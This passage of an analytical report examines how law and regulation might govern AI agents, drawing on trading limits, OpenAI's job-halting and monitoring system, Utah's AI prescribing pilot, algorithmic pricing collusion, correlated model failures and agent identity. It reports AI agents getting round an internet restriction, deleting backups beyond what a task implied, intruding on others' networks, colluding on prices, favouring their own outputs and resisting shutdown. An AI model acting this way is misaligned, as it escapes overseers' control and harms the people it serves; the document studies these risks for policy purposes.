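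Circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large price movement, apply to everyone in the market instead of one trading firm. The United States had used them since 1988, but the flash crash fell just short of their threshold. In June 2010 the SEC approved five-minute pauses for individual stocks whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. Since 2013 exchanges have instead blocked trades outside a moving price band, and paused trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. A pause for the whole market now starts when the S&P 500 falls by 7%. Each of these rules applies across exchanges, which addresses the problem of orders moving to other exchanges, as they did when Accenture's shares fell to one cent.

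A German law on high-frequency trading took effect in May 2013. It required firms that traded at high speed with their own money to hold a licence, even if they had no clients. Exchanges had to charge extra for excessive numbers of orders, and traders had to label orders produced by an algorithm. Labelling lets a regulator reconstruct what happened. The fee discourages a flood of orders, but it would have done little for Knight because it would have been charged only afterwards.

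The European Union followed with article 17 of MiFID II, its directive on financial markets, which has applied since January 2018. A firm that trades by algorithm must test its systems, monitor them, set limits on trading and prevent erroneous orders. The detailed standards under the directive add numbers and mechanisms:

- The firm sets a maximum value and volume for each order, and a maximum number of messages to the exchange.
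- After a set number of repeated executions, the system switches itself off until a designated employee turns it back on.
- A stop function can cancel all of the firm's unfilled orders at once.
- Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event.

A companion article requires orders to carry tags that identify the algorithm that generated them and the people responsible for it, so a supervisor who sees a strange burst of orders can quickly find out whom to call.

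### Do the trading rules work?

It is hard to measure how many disasters these rules have prevented, because serious failures are rare and regulators made many changes within a few years. The available evidence comes mostly from single events.

In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London office meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but entered the number in the wrong field, creating a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's automatic limits blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold shares worth $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order.

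British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million in 2024. They found that a pop-up had shown the trader 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss them without reading the rest. The warnings did not work at all. The hard limits worked within their scope, but the regulators criticised the bank for having none that would have rejected the whole basket.

Circuit breakers have a mixed record. They paused the American market four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and trading resumed in good order each time. An industry working group concluded they worked as intended. But on 24 August 2015, the newer rules for individual securities caused nearly 1,300 pauses. Many were in funds that hold a basket of shares, and traders struggled to price those funds while parts of the market kept stopping.

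China had a worse experience in January 2016, when it introduced rules that paused trading if the market fell 5% and closed the market for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, apparently in part because investors hurried to sell before the halt. The authorities dropped the rules after four trading days.

A limit on a single firm avoids this problem, because other traders do not expect it and so have no reason to rush to trade before it takes effect. But a firm that hits its limit halfway through a legitimate set of trades may be left with a risk it did not want. For an ordinary business using AI agents to buy supplies, a stopped purchase is usually a much smaller problem.

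### Acts without a price

Limits are unusually easy to apply to trading because every order has a price and a size and passes through a broker and an exchange. Exchanges can also cancel the worst trades afterwards. An AI agent that runs an office, by contrast, might answer a customer, delete a folder and change a supplier's bank details within one minute, and no single number measures all three actions. A spending cap would not stop the agent from deleting the folder, because that costs nothing.

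Some of the trading rules do not need prices, though. The European rule that switches off a trading system after repeated executions only requires counting them. A deployer could similarly let an agent delete 20 files or send 50 emails before it switches off and a person has to turn it back on. This limit is crude, since one email can do more harm than a thousand others, but it stops a fast agent from repeating a harmful action without limit before a person steps in.

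Delay is another substitute for a price. Suppose the agent's orders take effect only after a holding period, during which anyone can cancel them. An order then causes a loss only if nobody has stepped in by the time its holding period ends:

loss = actions per second × value per action × (seconds to detection − seconds of hold)

If detection comes before the holding period ends, the loss is zero. In the earlier example, a five-minute hold halves the loss to $30,000 and a ten-minute hold eliminates it. Office software already uses a hold when it keeps deleted files in a bin for 30 days. A hold restores the delay that cheque clearing used to provide by accident, and nobody has to put a value on the act. But a hold works only if somebody is checking while it lasts, and it is useless for acts that must be immediate, such as blocking a stolen card.

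Requiring a human to approve each action is the strictest form of delay. If each approval took ten seconds, an agent that takes two actions a second would need 20 people working without a break. If only one action in a thousand needs approval, one person has about seven to review each hour, which leaves time to think about them.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, takes this selective approach. The voluntary guidance advises organisations to restrict in advance which tools and data an agent can use, and to choose checkpoints at which a human must approve. Suitable checkpoints include irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions, and behaviour unusual for that agent. The framework also warns about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The dismissed warnings at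 Citigroup suggest that this is a problem with human approval generally.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or to assess creditworthiness. A shopping agent would probably fall outside that category. Under article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

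Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed it, partly because the technical standards companies need were late. The new date is 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

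Article 14 does not specify how quickly a person must be able to step in, whereas the EU's trading standards give a figure of five seconds. The article requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a fast system presumably needs fast controls. A stop button also helps only if somebody knows when to press it. If an AI system ranks job applicants overnight, a person can review the list in the morning before anyone receives a rejection, but if the system also sends the rejections, they may all have gone out before anyone presses the button.

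### Thirty-five seconds after the order

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, describes the company's safeguards from training to release, including a central system for halting research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system itself fails.

The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) explains that the stop works at the level of the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a particular program. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the system stores each job's permission to run for a short time before checking it again. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

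An agent placing two $50 orders a second would lose $3,500 in 35 seconds. But those 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop the agent, and the longest delays usually come before that. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI got round a restriction on internet access. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it, 日本時事新聞 reported. An agent making bad purchases at the same rate for that long would have spent close to $1 million. A faster switch would have saved very little of that, because most of the delay was in the human response.

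OpenAI has a partial answer to slow decisions. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a job stops if staff cannot clear the alert within that window, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. At Knight, by contrast, orders kept going out while staff tried to understand the fault. OpenAI's monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to produce their output. Half an hour is a long time for an agent that spends money, so the system does not replace a cap.

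The 35-second figure covers research jobs on OpenAI's own machines. A business that uses another company's agent may have no such switch. Stopping a model also does not undo what it has done. Its emails have already gone out, and a program it started on someone else's server may keep running. Knight still held billions of dollars in unwanted shares after its last order.

### Limits on acts nobody foresaw

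Critics of preset limits can fairly object that the worst failures are the ones nobody imagined. Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce its storage costs but forbids it to spend money or touch customer records. The agent deletes the backups, which a human employee would probably have asked about first. This breaks neither limit, and the company discovers the problem weeks later when it needs a backup.

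A limit can stop a failure whose cause nobody anticipated. Nobody at Knight foresaw that a disused function would start running again, but the SEC faulted the firm for having no control that compared the orders leaving its system with the orders coming in. Knight sent out nearly 19,000 orders for each one it received from a customer. Brokers do split large orders into smaller ones, but even a generous limit on the ratio of outgoing to incoming orders would have stopped the excess within moments.

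A deployer can also list what an agent may do and block everything else. The storage agent, for example, could have been allowed only to compress old files. Such a list blocks harmful acts that nobody foresaw, but it also blocks useful ones, and people deploy agents largely because agents can work out for themselves how to do a task.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) turn the objection into a legal argument for limits. In negligence law, the kind of harm generally has to be foreseeable, but its exact course does not. Published incidents have made it well known that agents exceed their instructions and take irreversible actions. A company therefore cannot excuse itself by saying that its agent was unpredictable, because it knew about that risk. They conclude that a responsible director could not approve such an agent without limiting its authority and making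 that authority revocable.

The argument is persuasive about who should pay, and it gives companies a strong reason to set limits but no guidance on where to set them. Blycha and colleagues also want the law to operate "at the time of each act", with software checking an agent's actions against legal rules. That would suit a clear prohibition or a spending limit, but it is much harder to check in a fraction of a second whether an act is reasonable.

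Another possibility is to rely on the agent's own judgement when the rules don't cover a situation. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, suggest adapting the methods that judges use to apply old rules to new situations. An agent might reason from similar past cases, or ask what a rule is meant to achieve. The storage agent could then have worked out that protecting customer records was pointless if it destroyed the only spare copies. An agent can make such judgements as fast as it acts, and no human supervisor can match that speed. But they accept that AI systems cannot yet handle the complex value judgements this often requires. An agent that has misunderstood its task may also misjudge the purpose of a rule, whereas a limit outside the agent would still hold.

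For some work, the deployer can avoid the choice between tight limits and trust by letting the agent work on a copy first. The storage agent would tidy a duplicate of the company's files at full speed and with few restrictions, and a person would compare the result with the original files before replacing them. The comparison would reveal missing backups even if nobody had thought to forbid their deletion. This works for files and code, but not for negotiating with a supplier, who hears each offer as soon as the agent makes it.

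## Copying: rules that assume each agent is a separate individual

An agent can safely work on a duplicate of a company's files because nobody treats the duplicate as the original. With some trade documents, however, who gets the goods depends on which copy is the original. A bill of lading is a carrier's receipt for cargo, and the carrier releases the cargo to whoever holds the paper. A merchant can therefore sell coffee that is still at sea by handing over the bill. If the bill were an ordinary file, the merchant could email it to three buyers, and each would have an equally good copy to present at the port.

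### From possession to control

The tests for writing, signature and original in the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce cannot prevent this, because a perfect copy passes all three. It is as readable as the first file, carries the same signature and is just as intact. For documents like the bill of lading, the 1996 law also required the message to be "unique". UNCITRAL dropped this requirement in its 2017 Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records. Its note on the law explains that it may be technically impossible to guarantee that nobody can duplicate a file (UNCITRAL, 2018). Paper offers no absolute guarantee either, but a sheet of paper is a single object, and merchants have had centuries to learn how far to trust it.

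The drafters focused on the paper document's purpose of stopping several people from claiming the same goods. Article 10 requires a reliable method to identify one record as "the electronic transferable record", to keep it intact, and to make it capable of being under someone's control for as long as it has any effect. The drafters left out adjectives such as "authoritative" because they might have reintroduced a uniqueness requirement, so the English text relies on the word "the" to single out the record.

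Article 11 then replaces possession with control. A person counts as possessing the record if a reliable method establishes that person's exclusive control over it and identifies them as the one in control. Transferring control has the same effect as handing over the paper. For example, a registry might list the merchant as the person in control, then replace the merchant with the buyer after the sale. The merchant may still have copies of the file but can't use them to claim the coffee.

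The law needs both articles because, as UNCITRAL pointed out, one person could have exclusive control over a record that exists in several copies, or several people could share control over a single record.

Control had to be a new concept because the old rule relied on the physical fact that a sheet of paper is in only one place at a time. Nobody had needed to write that limit down, but no property of a file could replace it, so the drafters had to create it by law.

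Part of this solution carries over to AI agents. A company that runs fifty instances of a purchasing agent can give only one of them the key that signs contracts, so suppliers only have to check the key. But control works for bills of lading because the spare copies do nothing, while an agent's spare copies treat patients, negotiate and set prices at the same time.

### One licence for every copy

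A medical licence certifies one person. The examination tests a sample of what that person knows, and the public also relies on safeguards such as years of supervised training, the limited number of patients one doctor can treat, and the doctor's risk of losing a career. *Passing is not entrusting* (Nica, Istrate and Povoa, 2026) notes that language models can now pass medical examinations but nobody can hold a model accountable for a clinical decision.

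Utah has gone furthest in letting software do a licensed person's work. Since January 2026, people there have been able to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines through an AI system made by Doctronic. The system checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new treatment or renew controlled substances.

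Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division does not license the software but promises not to take action against its unlicensed prescribing. The promise also covers the human doctor named on the prescription, even if that doctor never dealt with the patient. In ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, described this, whatever one calls it, as "giving something that is not human a medical license".

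The agreement uses a three-phase trial instead of an examination. Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone there. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

That would be a thorough test of a new doctor but a small one for a system that might serve a whole country. If reviewers checked 250 renewals and found no dangerous ones, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be as high as about 1.2% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a doctor who renews 2,000 prescriptions a year would make 24 dangerous renewals, while a model that renews a million would make 12,000. A perfect record over all 1,250 patients would lower the limit to about 0.24%, which is still 2,400 in a million. The number of test cases therefore has to grow with the number of people the model will serve.

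From January to September, the system received only 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to company data cited in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Doctronic reports 97% agreement with human doctors and no harm to patients. In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI on safety grounds.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the programme only after it had started, asked the state in April to suspend it. The board's letter is close to a functional analysis. The board argued that a refill needs a doctor's authorisation because each one is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the medicine still works. Eleven of the board's fourteen members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to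 Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

Doctronic's list of questions covers much of this. But researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, whom Nonalgorithmic quotes, found no public evidence that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. It may know about a blood test only if the patient mentions it. A busy doctor will sometimes forget to look up a result, but a system without access to results can't look them up for any patient. The board's letter describes how refills should work, but Doctronic's proposal claims that doctors often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. Where that is true, the AI's questions are an improvement.

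Other states are considering actual licences. The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* (2026) would create a "board of autonomous medical practice", and the licence would go to the company that operates the service, according to BillTrack50's *IA HSB766* (2026). A lobbyist for independent doctors objected that the existing boards already adapt their rules as medicine changes, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026). A similar Idaho bill would require background checks and plans for winding down the service, according to a review by the Idaho Freedom Foundation, a free-market group.

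Licensing the company meets the objection about accountability, since a company can lose its licence. But the Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, states, "Instead of regulating code, we regulate the service". This approach leaves out the code, which is the one thing all the copies share, and a background check on the owners cannot show how next month's update will change the advice.

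### One model on both sides

A law firm that acts for the seller of a warehouse generally cannot act for the buyer too. American rules usually treat one lawyer's conflict of interest as the whole firm's, because colleagues talk to each other. In some cases the firm can still take the matter if it sets up an information barrier, under which the lawyer with the conflict may not work on the matter, open its files or discuss it.

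Suppose that the buyer and seller each use an AI agent, and both agents are instances of the same model. If the purpose of the rule is to protect secrets, software does better than a law firm. Two instances share no memory unless somebody connects them, and an engineer can check the connections, which nobody can do with two lawyers at lunch. The barrier would have to cover the developer as well, because a company that trains its next model on both sides' conversations could carry secrets across. If the purpose is undivided loyalty, separate instructions go a long way, since neither instance gains anything from the other side's success. (The developer may gain, if one side is a bigger customer.)

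A third problem has no counterpart in the rules for lawyers, because no two lawyers have the same mind. O'Keefe expects agents to become very good at predicting what their own copies are thinking, but a party can exploit the similarity between copies even without a clever agent. For example, a seller can open an ordinary account with the model the buyer uses, ask it to play the buyer with a secret price limit, and rehearse the negotiation a thousand times with different limits. If the model tends to slow down when it gets within 5% of its limit, the seller can estimate the real buyer's limit from the real buyer's offers, even though no secret has crossed any barrier.

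When a human agent's clients have conflicting interests, the usual remedy is to tell them and ask for their consent. Telling them would also help when both sides use the same AI model, because a buyer who knows this can switch to another model or give the agent an unusual strategy. Banning the use of one model on both sides would be excessive when a handful of models do most of the world's negotiating.

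The same difficulty affects rules that require a second person, such as a second signature on a large payment. Two people catch more errors than one because they make different errors. A second instance of the same model is likely to share the weakness that caused the first one's mistake, and it may also judge the first one's work too leniently. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that language models gave their own summaries higher scores than other summaries that human judges considered equally good. A bank that wants the protection of two signatures should therefore at least use a different model for the second. Whether two instances are legally one actor or two is a separate question, which Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, illustrate with a household agent that makes seventeen copies of itself.

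### Rivals that share a pricing system

Competition law lets rivals charge the same price as long as they decide on it separately. Two petrol stations may match each other's posted prices, but their owners break the law if they agree on a price, because section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. This distinction works fairly well for people because they find it hard to keep prices high together without talking, and their conversations leave evidence such as witnesses and emails.

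Software can collude without communicating. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, yet they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival, the rival cut its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, far more than would be practical for a real shop.

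Language models can keep prices above the competitive level without practising first. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 run competing firms for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The copies soon settled on prices above the competitive level. Prices were lower, though still above that level, when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The copies without that hint wrote about avoiding a price war more often in their plans.

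The experiment used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and a mathematical model of a market with two sellers. The earlier programs also show that rivals can end up with high prices without identical software, but sharing a model makes this easier. Two shops that buy the same pricing agent with the same default instructions get the same approach to price wars without communicating. There is also some evidence from real markets. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software.

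Courts and legislators have so far concentrated on shared data. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that the software drew on confidential lease data from competing landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using this data to recommend current rents and could train its models on it only once it was at least 12 months old. It would also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing.

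The human comparison works well in that case, because landlords who used a consultant to pass confidential information between them would face similar legal trouble. It works less well when rivals use the same method without sharing confidential information. In *Gibson v Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The software did not pool the hotels' confidential data, and the court found no restraint of trade in competitors independently buying the same product.

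California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, goes a little further. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method, used by two or more people, that draws on competitor data to influence a price. The data need not be confidential, so the definition could well include an AI agent that looks up rivals' prices on the web. The statute forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and also forbids coercing anyone to adopt the price it recommends. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to plead facts that tend to rule out independent action.

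But two shops that each ask the same model for the most profitable price, like the firms in the GPT-4 experiment, haven't agreed on anything or coerced anyone, so they would probably comply with AB 325 while charging their customers more.

A ban on selling one model to competitors would cover this case, but it would deprive small shops of a useful product, including in markets where the software lowers prices. It would be better for a regulator to repeat the experiment with the real product before it goes on sale, by putting several copies in a simulated market and seeing what they charge. If prices drift upwards, the regulator could require different default instructions. Regulators can't test human sales managers this way. They would have to vary the simulation, though, because a vendor could tune its product to pass a known test.

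### The arithmetic of a shared flaw

If 10,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of a serious failure on any given day, the expected number of failures is 10 a day, whether or not the agents have anything in common.

If the agents fail independently, the number of failures per day stays close to 10. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 3, and a day with more than 30 failures will practically never happen. If the agents are copies that all fail together, none fail on 999 days out of 1,000 and all 10,000 fail on the remaining day. The standard deviation is then about 316. Such a disaster happens roughly once every three years, with no failures recorded before it.

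Most real cases lie somewhere in between. For N agents that each fail with probability p, where ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two of them, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is:

variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent agents. The rest comes from pairs of agents failing together. Each agent can fail with any of the N − 1 others, so even a weak correlation between two agents adds up across all the pairs.

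| Correlation between any two agents (ρ) | Standard deviation of daily failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 100 |
| 1 | 316 |

A correlation of only 0.01 makes the spread ten times as wide. It arises, for example, if one failure in a hundred comes from a flaw that affects every copy at once and the other 99 are independent accidents. For copies of a single model, the shared fraction is probably larger.

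Different models also often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, far more often than they would by guessing. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Goel and colleagues likewise found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

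The 60% figure measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, so it can't be used as a value for ρ, which measures how often they go wrong on the same occasion. Exam questions also don't show how often agents fail at real work. Still, the results suggest that buying from two suppliers gives less protection than it appears to.

People's errors are correlated too. Thousands of American doctors overprescribed opioids after hearing the same reassuring claims about addiction. But the practice took years to spread, and some doctors never adopted it, so their patients could serve as a comparison group. Copies of one model may all make the same error at once, leaving no such group.

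Rules about capacity rely on failures being spread out. A hospital that can treat ten poisoned patients a day cannot treat 10,000. Insurers face the same problem because they count on claims arriving separately.

A limit on market share is the most direct remedy. If ten unrelated models each run 1,000 of the agents, and the copies of each model still fail together, the standard deviation drops from 316 to 100. If the models' failures instead have a correlation of 0.5, it drops only to about 234.

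A limit can also push people onto worse models. Suppose the best model fails 0.1% of the time, the second best 0.3%, and a rule splits the agents equally between them. Expected failures double from 10 to 20 a day, and the standard deviation remains about 316, but the typical disaster now involves 5,000 agents instead of 10,000. Whether that is worth twice as many failures depends on what happens in a disaster. It might be for hospital prescribing, where emergency capacity is scarce, but surely not for drafting letters.

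### Approving a version, and recalling it

A doctor's licence stays valid when the doctor's habits change because doctors change slowly. A developer can replace a model overnight and keep its name, so approval has to apply to a specific version, meaning a particular trained model together with the instructions, tools and data sources that shape what it does.

Utah's trial of Doctronic's AI bases its three review phases on the number of patients, and none of them starts again after a software update. Doctronic's proposal provides for regular updates and for feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, so the software that renews the two-thousandth prescription could differ a good deal from the software that doctors checked on the first 250. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reported in October that the state had added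 three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

Medical device regulators have a more developed answer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a plan that specifies in advance which changes a manufacturer may make. Updates outside the plan may need new validation, according to the review article *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology*. The manufacturer can therefore make small corrections without seeking full approval each time, but cannot replace the whole model unnoticed. Whether the FDA will apply its rules to Doctronic is unclear. The company's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which US states regulate. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to an AP report republished by ABC News.

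Retesting can be quick. The state could keep the cases that doctors have already reviewed, run the new version on all of them in an afternoon, and send doctors only those where its decision has changed. It could also change one detail of a case, such as the patient's age or sex, and see whether the decision changes. Copies are easier to test this way than doctors, who cannot forget a patient and decide again. Old cases do not cover new medicines or new kinds of patients, so each round also needs some new cases.

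Audits like this depend on access to records. The Utah agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision point for review. But it exempts the AI from the telehealth rule that patients must be able to get their medical records, so a patient who suspects a mistake may have less evidence than the state does.

Copies are also easier to correct than separate people, because the same fix can be applied to all of them. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The following month, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars and corrected the faulty response.

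The penalty also applied to every copy. California had already suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, also accusing the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology, and the suspension took the whole driverless fleet off the state's roads. A regulator can suspend a whole fleet when people have other ways to get home. Utah can end its agreement with Doctronic at any time and for any reason, which is easy while the AI has completed fewer than 600 renewals. If a million patients relied on it, switching it off would leave many of them without their heart medicine, and the state might hesitate even if it had found a serious flaw. This is another reason to limit market share, or at least to require a substitute that can take over.

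If a developer fixes every copy of an agent at once, a mistake in the fix can break them all. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. The company has since released such updates in stages. If a developer first updates 100 of 10,000 agents and waits a day, a new flaw that appears within that day affects at most 100 agents. However, the flaw the update was meant to fix remains in the other 9,900 for an extra day, so an urgent repair may justify skipping the stages.

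A recall is complete only if someone can reach every copy. Cruise owned its cars and Doctronic runs its own service, so each could reach every copy, but a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot withdraw it from people who already have it, many of whom will have modified their copies. Blycha and colleagues define an AI agent to include any copy it makes of itself, and they warn that models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. A recall order could use the same definition, but enforcing it would require finding copies that no human had decided to make.

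## Identity: linking acts to principals and telling agents apart

Nobody can recall an agent, fine it or warn others about it without first knowing which agent it is. Identifying people is seldom a problem in law, because a person has a body and a name. An AI agent has neither, and although it may have an account or a digital key, these serve only some of the same purposes.

### What a body and a name provide

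Suppose a builder takes a deposit for a new roof and never comes back. The customer can sue, post a bad review or complain to the licensing board. These remedies work only if someone can find the builder, if the person who faces the consequences is still the person who took the money, and if that person has something to lose, such as savings, future customers or freedom.

A human body is in one place at a time, lasts for decades and can be imprisoned. A name links that body to bank accounts, court judgments and past customers. Fraudsters who use false names still have the same bodies. Lawmakers could therefore write "the offender shall pay a fine" and assume that the offender would still exist when the fine was due.

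With AI agents, these properties come apart:

| | Can others find it? | Does it last? | What can it lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Usually, by name and body | For life | Money, reputation, freedom |
| Model | Yes, through its developer | Until the developer replaces it | Its users, including innocent ones |
| Instance | Only if someone kept logs | Minutes to months | Usually nothing |
| Account | Through the company that opened it | As long as the holder wants it | Its balance and its history |
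| Credential | Through whoever issued it | Until it expires or the issuer cancels it | The permissions it carries |

The instance took the action, but it is the hardest to find afterwards. Suspending the model is an easier option because the model is easy to find, but this also cuts off thousands of people whose instances did nothing wrong.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues that people who act for others behave loyally partly because they care about their reputation, future income, property and freedom. An AI agent doesn't feel these pressures, so the paper concludes that liability cannot discipline a model directly.

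### Seventeen copies and a knock at the door

Arbel and colleagues set their story of the household agent in 2030. The agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude, offers to speed up a slow internet connection, and the owner taps "Yes". It makes seventeen copies of itself. Some test the connection, and others consult a service that runs on an OpenAI model. Small, cheap agents running the open-source model Qwen examine the router and look for nearby networks. Amazon's Alexa, which manages the home, coordinates with them all. Twenty minutes later, Alexa reports that the connection can be 60% better and offers to show the technical details, but the owner declines.

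Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door. An AI agent had entered default passwords, and the home network has been using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's. That may be a federal crime. The owner asks Claude to investigate. Claude finds that the Qwen agents had consulted a crowd-sourced mapping service called MeshBoost, and that an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had approved one of the routes. Nobody says that agent is theirs, and the Qwen agents stopped running months ago.

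Arbel and colleagues use "thin identity" to mean a reliable link from each act to a human or corporate principal. With such a link, the FBI could tell whether build 3847.20b was working for the homeowner, for MeshBoost or for a stranger who had set a trap. Banks already do something similar when they check who their customers are. But everyone who uses agents risks liability for them, and so has a reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace. Starting a new instance is also far easier than stealing a person's identity.

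Thick identity is a way of sorting agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a sanction reaches the one that misbehaved. The article illustrates why this matters with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never change Betty's behavior. But if both twins are happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna may confess to everything so that Betty can carry on, and only punishing both will work. In a similar real case, a Brazilian court ordered two identical twins to each pay child support because a DNA test could not show which was the father and neither would admit it.

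The seventeen copies resemble the cooperative twins if they all share one goal, and the indifferent twins if each cares only about its own task. An outsider can't easily tell which case applies, since two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals. An agent may also change gradually as its developer updates the model and its user rewrites the instructions, until it is unclear whether it is still the same agent.

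In 2025, Palisade Research told models that a computer held "the only copy of you", and models that already resisted shutdown resisted more often. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. The evidence is weak, because the wording also presents shutdown as something to worry about, which could itself change a model's behaviour.

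### Is it enough to find the human?

The law professor Jack Balkin wrote in 2015 that the "key question for law" is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when robots cause benefits or injuries. If so, a court needs only thin identity. The rules on automated contracts fit this view, as does *Agents Aren't Agents*, which treats whoever deploys the system as the legal agent.

Arbel and colleagues disagree, partly because the human may be dead, abroad or bankrupt. They also argue that a human who is easy to find may have been unable to prevent the harm. If a Walmart employee murders someone, the law may hold Walmart responsible, but it always preserves the option of punishing the employee, who knew about the plan and could have chosen not to carry it out. AI agents likewise make many decisions that no human reviews, and reviewing them all would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

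The practical argument is less convincing than it looks, because an agent whose principal is bankrupt usually has no money either. The comparison with Walmart also overlooks that a developer can, to some extent, run an agent through a thousand simulated shifts, rewrite its character and block certain actions outright, none of which Walmart can do with a job applicant. A developer that must pay for the harm its agents cause has a reason to do all three. But a developer loses most of that control once it publishes a model for anyone to download, and testing can't reveal everything.

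The main question is whether a sanction can influence an agent at all. Arbel and colleagues note that agents already adjust to obstacles and costs, and in their online simulation, language models change their choices as the expected legal penalties change. This shows that a model responds to a penalty described in advance, but not that imposing the penalty would set the agent back. An instance that stops running when its task ends has no later activity for a penalty to disrupt. But if an agent has run a business for two years with its own budget, freezing that budget stops it from pursuing whatever goals it has.

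Balkin's view therefore works for a shopping agent that exists for ten minutes, but it gets weaker as agents run longer and manage more money. For those agents, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company that humans own and AI agents run.

Reputation doesn't require full thick identity. A supplier deciding whether to trust a purchasing agent would benefit greatly from knowing how the same version, with the same instructions, behaved in its last thousand deals, even without knowing the agent's goals.

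### The price of a new name

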